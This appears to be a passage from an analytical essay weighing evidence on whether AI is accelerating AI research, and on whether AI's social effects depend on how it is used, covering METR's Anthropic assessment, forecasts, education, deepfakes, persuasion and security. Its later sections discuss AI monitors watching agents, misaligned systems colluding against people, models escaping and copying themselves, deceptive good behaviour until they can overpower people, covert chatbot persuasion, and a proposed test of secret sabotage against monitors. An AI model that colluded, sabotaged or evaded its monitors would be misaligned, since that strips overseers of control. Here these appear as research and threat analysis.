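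Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a realist would most want to see the analysis of bottlenecks, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted that too.

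Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that many of METR's measures come from tests a computer can mark, so they share the usual weakness of benchmarks. This does limit the finding, and METR accepts that the link to broader ability is uncertain. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic was about to go public, which gave it a reason to look impressive.

Anthropic's earlier statements don't look like exaggeration, though. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading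 indicator.

Mowshowitz adds, in Cotra's favour, that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at the released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. So outsiders were already learning about the acceleration late.

METR's finding is perhaps twice as likely if AI will transform the economy within ten years as if the change will take several decades. That would raise a 30% probability of rapid change to about 46%. The likelihood ratio would be higher if the evidence were public, or if faster progress in the laboratory reliably led to faster change elsewhere.

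### Anthropic's threshold and Google's two statements

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

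In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast by a company that knows its own plans. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic and METR relied on much of the same internal data, so the company's announcement adds little to METR's estimate.

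Google DeepMind seemed to find the opposite. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

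In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and Anthropic says it has not reached that point yet.

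On the looser definition, Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with the October report. AI can help with much of the work while progress stays on trend, if each advance is harder to find than the last. The report deserves more weight than the interview because it contains a measurement rather than an opinion. Its finding is about 0.8 times as likely if change will be rapid as if it will be gradual, which would lower the probability of rapid change from 46% to about 41%.

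### Have AI companies handed over authority?

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine having full access to AI companies' logs, staff surveys and internal experiments, and finding that the companies were rapidly giving AI systems deference "in really broad domains", with AI working at the level of a team leader, making procurement decisions and moving significant amounts of money. She asked whether that would change his view of how suddenly the effects might reach everyone else. He said it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

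Part of that access now exists. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's research AI performs and how people oversee the agents. The company rates work from level 0, where AI has no involvement, to level 5, where humans have none. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

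By August, Claude led about 26% of the research and development that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. None of the work had reached level 5 by August. If Claude overrates its own part in the work, the 26% figure is too high, but the same bias in both months couldn't easily explain such a large rise.

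The oversight figures may be better evidence of deference. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another automatic system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, but only the 50 or so most serious go to a person. Anthropic's staff therefore rely on other AI systems to check nearly everything its agents do. This is a kind of deference, though an agent making a million small decisions under instruction has much less authority than a manager making a single large decision.

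The deference test is therefore partly met. Anthropic has rapidly handed research tasks over to AI, and research is the domain that matters most to Cotra's argument. But Cotra also asked about broad domains, team leadership and money, and the public evidence shows no AI with authority over staff or a budget. The test would be much closer to being met if there were reports that AI was deciding which research projects to fund and that people rarely overruled it. Narayanan doesn't think the 26% is enough.

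### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart in September, in a note on his Substack account, aisnakeoil. He praised the company's openness but said the chart didn't show that an intelligence explosion was close, because people were running together six different things. With examples added, they are:

1. Delegating a task: a researcher asks an AI to clean a dataset and checks the result.
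2. Automating a task: the AI cleans the dataset well enough that nobody has to check.
3. Automating a process: AI runs a whole research project, including the parts nobody wrote down as tasks.
4. Faster progress: better models arrive sooner as a result.
5. Recursive self-improvement: the better models then do the research that produces their own successors.
6. An intelligence explosion: each generation arrives much faster than the last.

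He expects a human bottleneck to remain as AI moves along this chain. People can hand AI the work they understand well enough to specify, and their own jobs shift to the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He predicts that even automating all the tasks in most office jobs wouldn't cause a sudden break. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since teams still need engineers even if AI writes nearly all their code.

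Narayanan also doubts that making individual researchers more productive speeds up science. By most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress has slowed. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He says it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies that rely on AI for research.

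Even the fifth step could mean very different things. In his July keynote, Narayanan said a company might claim recursive self-improvement because an AI had tried many small changes to a model's design and kept the ones that worked. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search", a method that long predates today's AI. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve it. He expects AI to make models faster and more efficient first, since a computer can check those improvements, and to have much more trouble with originality.

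These distinctions are useful, and they place the 26% figure near the start of the chain. METR's estimate, published six weeks after his note, is harder to reconcile with his view because it concerns the fourth step, faster progress. If METR is right, AI research is not repeating the pattern in software, where much more code led to only modestly more releases.

Narayanan could answer that benchmark scores aren't true progress, which he says becomes clear only in retrospect. That answer has some merit, but if nobody can recognise true progress until long afterwards, no measurement could show in time that he was wrong. It would help if he named a result he would accept as real acceleration, such as agents becoming twice as reliable each year on work they weren't trained for.

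He thinks the human bottleneck is good because people need enough contact with the research to stay in control. He worries that full recursive self-improvement would remove that contact, and he welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. So his forecast that people will remain involved depends partly on companies choosing to keep them involved.

### How a bottleneck caps the gain

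A simple model, like the one for faster coding, shows how much a human bottleneck could hold AI back. Suppose AI makes some of the work of research *k* times as fast, and a share *s* of the original time goes on work that it can't speed up at all. Then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

However large *k* becomes, the total can never exceed 1/*s*.

| Share AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 100 times as fast | Cap |
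|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If half the work can't be sped up, making the other half 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves little extra time. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same arithmetic to code, assuming that nothing can substitute for the work that can't be sped up.

The model also implies that METR's estimate can't settle the dispute. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI has made the affected work 10 times as fast, then about 54% of the work can't be sped up and the overall speedup is capped at 1.8, so the acceleration is nearly over. If AI has made the affected work only three times as fast, then about 38% can't be sped up and the cap is 2.6, so progress can still accelerate further. A later measurement of a threefold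 overall speedup would rule out both cases because it exceeds both caps.

AI could raise the cap by learning to do the stuck work itself, such as choosing which questions to study. If researchers spend the time waiting for experiments to run, companies could buy more chips, or AI could pick experiments so well that researchers needed fewer of them. The cap disappears only if *s* falls to zero. Strong AGI would remove the human part of *s*, but making chips and running experiments would still take time.

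Economists often use a different model, in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. Cotra uses a model of this kind to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Better AI models come from both more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra gives a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

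Methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In Cotra's model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that rate without more computing power therefore requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Faster discovery also uses up good ideas sooner, so she suggests that researchers now need a speed-up of perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

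In this model, the speedup has no cap. Researchers who worked 100 times as fast would make discoveries 10 times as fast, even with no extra computing power for experiments. The model probably overestimates the speedup at the extreme, since a brilliant researcher with no computers would learn very little about training AI. But the fixed-share model underestimates it, because a researcher with more time to think can often design an experiment that needs less computing power. The true speedup is likely somewhere between the two, and the redacted analysis of bottlenecks may be the best evidence of where.

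### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Even without a cap, progress may not keep accelerating. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and futurist who is usually very optimistic about technology, argued in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

The strength of the loop is the size of each improvement in AI relative to the one that led to it. The loop sustains itself if its strength is at least 1. On a simple reading, Naam puts the present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10% improvement would then lead to a further 1 to 2%, followed by much smaller gains, and the total would level off at about 11 to 12.5%. AI would still improve quickly because companies keep adding chips and people, but the loop itself would contribute little.

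Naam's main reason is that progress keeps getting harder. Companies have had to increase their resources exponentially to keep a steady pace, and they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also said there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report has since weakened that point, though a doubling in one year does not amount to runaway acceleration. Naam admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he wants better data.

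Cotra's calculation gives Naam some support. If researchers had to work 10 times as fast to double the pace of progress, they would have to work 100 times as fast to double it again by the same relation, which is a steep diminishing return. But AI may have produced the first tenfold gain within a year or two, which no company could ever have done by hiring. It is unclear whether the next tenfold gain will come as quickly. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, whereas Naam's estimate implies that the acceleration will fade.

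### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The *AI 2027* group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. The forecasts use different milestones, so their dates should be compared with care. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, at which the company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

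| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year, medians somewhat later |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians from 2030 to 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
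| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The later dates that the team forecast in 2025 fit its own scorecard, which showed slower progress than in the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then explained why the team had moved the dates earlier again. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as the team had previously estimated. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year. The dates in the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), were only slightly earlier.

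METR's report caused the jump in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

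Most of their methods gave a date in 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and so did extending Anthropic's automation levels. Extending its staff's reports of their own speed gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on data from one company. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the recent acceleration, several of them will be wrong together. The filtered model has a further weakness. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and that result then occurs, progress may really be faster than predicted, but the model or the measurement may also be wrong. Keeping only the futures that match the result assumes that both are right. Lifland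 and colleagues discuss what their model got wrong in part of their update, but reach no firm conclusion.

Their new forecast has a date, unlike many claims in this dispute. If 2027 ends and the leading companies still depend on human researchers to choose and judge the most important work, Narayanan's bottleneck will look much more plausible. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, so both sides should agree now on what would count as a slowdown. Outsiders can't directly observe which researchers a company would choose to keep, but if Anthropic continues to publish its automation levels, they can see whether level 5 has risen from zero, where it stood in August 2026.

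## Whether institutions or the technology decide if the effects are good

Even if AI transforms the economy quickly, it could leave people better or worse off. Optimists such as Andreessen and pessimists such as MIRI mostly expect the technology itself to determine which, while realists think it depends on how people use and govern AI.

If use and rules matter more than the technology itself, AI's effects should vary with the setting instead of being similar in most places. This realist prediction is a bit too easy to confirm, because results vary across almost any group of studies, if only by chance. A harder test is to keep the AI the same and change the rules or how people use it. If the effect then goes from harmful to harmless, the AI alone didn't determine it.

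Researchers have made comparisons like this in education and politics. They can't easily do so for something like labour's falling share of income, because there is no second American economy with different laws.

### Chatbots in schools

In the 1998 manifesto, Bennahum and the other signers wrote that wiring schools would not save them. They accepted that computers could "augment" teaching, but thought it would be a serious mistake to rely on them as a cure. Later research mostly supports this view. According to the summary in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), giving students computers and internet access has not consistently raised their achievement. Programs that adapt to each student's level and give immediate feedback have done better, particularly in mathematics. A chatbot can give that kind of feedback, but it can also do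 students' homework for them.

By the end of June 2026, a Stanford University database held 1,686 papers on AI in education. In a review that November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues judged that only 52 of the papers they examined gave strong evidence about cause and effect. They found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. Much of the evidence comes from universities, and none of it shows whether gains last in the long term.

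*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots built on GPT-4 in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints without revealing the answer. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did 127% better on the practice problems and, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, about as well on the exam as students without AI.

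Both groups used the same model, so the model can't explain this difference. The result is good evidence against the idea that AI has a fixed effect on learning. It is weaker evidence that AI helps, since the safeguards removed most of the harm but added no lasting benefit.

Withholding answers doesn't always help students learn either. Walker and colleagues describe a later trial with 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who first had to work through hints. The realist is right that the effect depends on the design, but a school also needs to know which design will work, and nobody can yet predict that reliably.

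Ordinary chatbots can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let some students use any AI they liked and didn't let the others use AI at all. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the group without AI scored 56% and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

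In the same experiment, the gains lasted for students who asked AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay. This fits the realist view, but only 9% of the AI users had it write the essay. That is roughly seven people, if about half the students could use AI and 70% of those did. Students also chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A larger trial took place in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that teachers in 24 of 48 mathematics classrooms used Google's AI in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked with it in pairs before the teacher led a class discussion. These students' scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile.

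Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google estimated that a student one standard deviation above average in ability gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. The same AI in the same lessons could therefore widen the gap between students.

Although Google was testing its own product, it calls the programme "not a technological fix" because teachers planned and led the lessons. But the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the pair work and discussion that came with it.

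AI for teachers has had opposite effects in different places. Sungu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, gave a general teaching chatbot to some of the teachers at a chain of Turkish schools. Motivation among those teachers' students fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Average exam results didn't change, but results fell among students of the weaker teachers. In an American trial with 900 tutors, an AI suggested what to say during mathematics sessions, and students of the weaker tutors gained the most. The Turkish teachers mostly used AI to write lesson materials, which they barely revised, so they may have handed over work that the American tutors still did themselves. But the two trials used different tools, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between the two Turkish chatbots.

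Rules about how to use AI don't always make much difference. In a trial with 6,997 American middle school students, adding an AI tutor to a mathematics program did not improve learning overall. When students also had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on, the AI tutor helped them on one of the items they had practised but not on the broader test. Optimists should find this trial discouraging, and so should realists who think a sensible rule is enough to make AI useful.

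### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) would mislead voters on a large scale. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that this would not happen. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case of AI use in that year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected.

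Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 election deepfakes and judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to read his typed messages to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. They argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them and are looking for more.

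Their prediction did well, but the study is weaker evidence than its headline number suggests. WIRED could list only the cases that somebody noticed, and counting cases doesn't measure how many votes they changed. The argument about cost also applies better to one fake than to many. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the best-known American example, a phone message imitating Joe Biden, in 20 minutes for $1. At that price, a thousand versions for different towns would cost about $1,000, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars without AI, at a few hundred dollars each.

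The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Penalties like these may do more to deter deceptive uses of AI than Narayanan and Kapoor's account allows. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes how influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception could bring legal penalties and damage their reputations. It criticises explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including some by Kapoor and Narayanan, as too focused on technology. If that is right, the realists were correct about the outcome but underrated how much institutions contributed to it.

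### Persuasion in the open and in secret

A chatbot that argues with voters one at a time could be more dangerous than a fake video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader across nearly 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

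AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. AI also beat professional fundraisers. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more than those who had had a neutral conversation, while those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more.

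These results cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad to have done it, so the forecast could still be right. But AI is clearly better than trained people at persuasion in text, so the forecast now holds only if AI is not meaningfully better when the act is against the person's own interests.

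How much this matters for democracy depends on whether such conversations happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

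The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The secret campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention basic income, its remarks were much shorter than in the open conversation. People in this group were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it, which would give a company a commercial reason to limit such campaigns.

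This is strong evidence that the setting can matter more than the AI's ability. But people's main protection in this experiment was their lack of interest in talking about politics, which isn't an institution and could change. Velez and colleagues used a restrained instruction and did not train the model to persuade. A company willing to do more could have a larger effect, though users would also be more likely to notice.

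Once a conversation with a chatbot starts, people's judgement offers little protection. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were barely more likely to suspect that they had been misled. Time helps more, as AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. But a campaign only needs the effect to last until election day, so rules for the companies that build and deploy chatbots may matter a great deal.

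### Attackers and defenders in computer security

Cotra asked Narayanan whether there was some level of ability beyond which people should not develop AI, at least without years of preparation. He said he would be convinced that there was if the balance in computer security shifted towards attackers as AI became more capable. In 2025 he saw no sign of such a shift in any field.

People who expect such a shift usually argue that a defender has to protect every part of a system, while an attacker needs only one way in. Narayanan replies that a well-designed system has several layers of protection, and that defenders can also use AI to find their own weak points first. Either argument could be right, so he wants to measure the balance directly. He would base the test on a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems attacked and defended one another. The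 contest ended in 2016, and as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it.

Without such a contest, people have to rely on counts of software flaws. According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic, the 2026 total was already more than double the 2025 total by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

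A steady 1.4% of twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws. Repairs are also slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. For every flaw marked as fixed, more than 20 others had been reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed.

These figures don't show whether the balance is shifting towards attackers, because they are about equally likely either way. A rising count could mean that defenders are finding old flaws before criminals do. The figures also leave out the damage from attacks and any flaws that attackers have kept secret.

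The slow repairs do pose a problem for the realist, though. AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other part of the job, but people still have to check each repair and install it on machines they can't easily switch off. Realists expect the same kind of bottleneck to slow down AI's benefits. Here it slows down defenders but not criminals, who can act without anyone's approval.

### What if people lose control?

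In every experiment above, people could change the AI's instructions or switch it off. People who fear an AI takeover think the danger begins when an AI can resist correction. They too would expect today's chatbots to help some students and harm others, so they can accept all the results and remain just as worried. The evidence counts against people who think today's AI is bound to do good or bound to do harm, but it barely affects the argument about superintelligence.

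Defenders are likely to rely on AI to watch other AI, as Anthropic already does with its agents. Cotra worries that very powerful systems with the wrong goals might cooperate with one another against people, in which case adding more AI defenders could make matters worse.

The realist answer is resilience. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they extend it to more gradual harms. Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, so safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult.

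He thinks many safety proposals make society more fragile because they try to prevent a dangerous situation altogether. If companies keep every model locked up, for instance, nobody gets practice dealing with one that escapes, and the first to escape might be very strong. If weak models spread first, people can develop an "immune system" against them and strengthen it as the models improve.

This argument works best when each new threat is only a little stronger than the last and people can survive it. Banks, for example, can learn from many small frauds before they face a large one. The argument is weaker for pandemics, where a single failure could kill millions, and Narayanan agrees that the world is badly prepared for those even without AI. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, defenders also have less time between model generations. An AI that behaved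 well until it was strong enough to overpower people would give them no small failures to learn from.

Narayanan assumes there will be clear warning signs. If there are none, he says, the most likely reason is that people weren't doing enough of the right measurements. This makes his assumption hard to disprove, because after any surprise he could say that someone should have measured something else.

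Narayanan was more definite when Cotra asked about a hypothetical controlled trial showing that AI could already guide untrained people through making a dangerous virus. He would prefer to control access to the necessary materials, but he said he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was strong enough and a pause would keep such AI away from attackers. So he accepts that resilience might sometimes be too slow.

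A contest like DARPA's could test resilience against human attackers. An independent organisation could run one every year, with the newest models and equal budgets on both sides. The chance that attackers' success rate would rise in two consecutive years by the end of 2029 might be 50% if stronger AI favours attackers and 15% if it doesn't. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that stronger AI favours attackers should raise that estimate to about 59% if the rise happened, or lower it to about 20% if the contests took place and the rise didn't happen.

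Cotra's worry requires a different test, because in a contest like this every AI is on the side its owners chose. Researchers could instruct some agents to secretly sabotage the work they are given, and measure how often equally capable AI monitors catch them. If the monitors missed more sabotage with each new generation, and especially if they were more lenient towards copies of themselves, that result would count heavily against building up defences gradually, and it would come while people could still switch the systems off.
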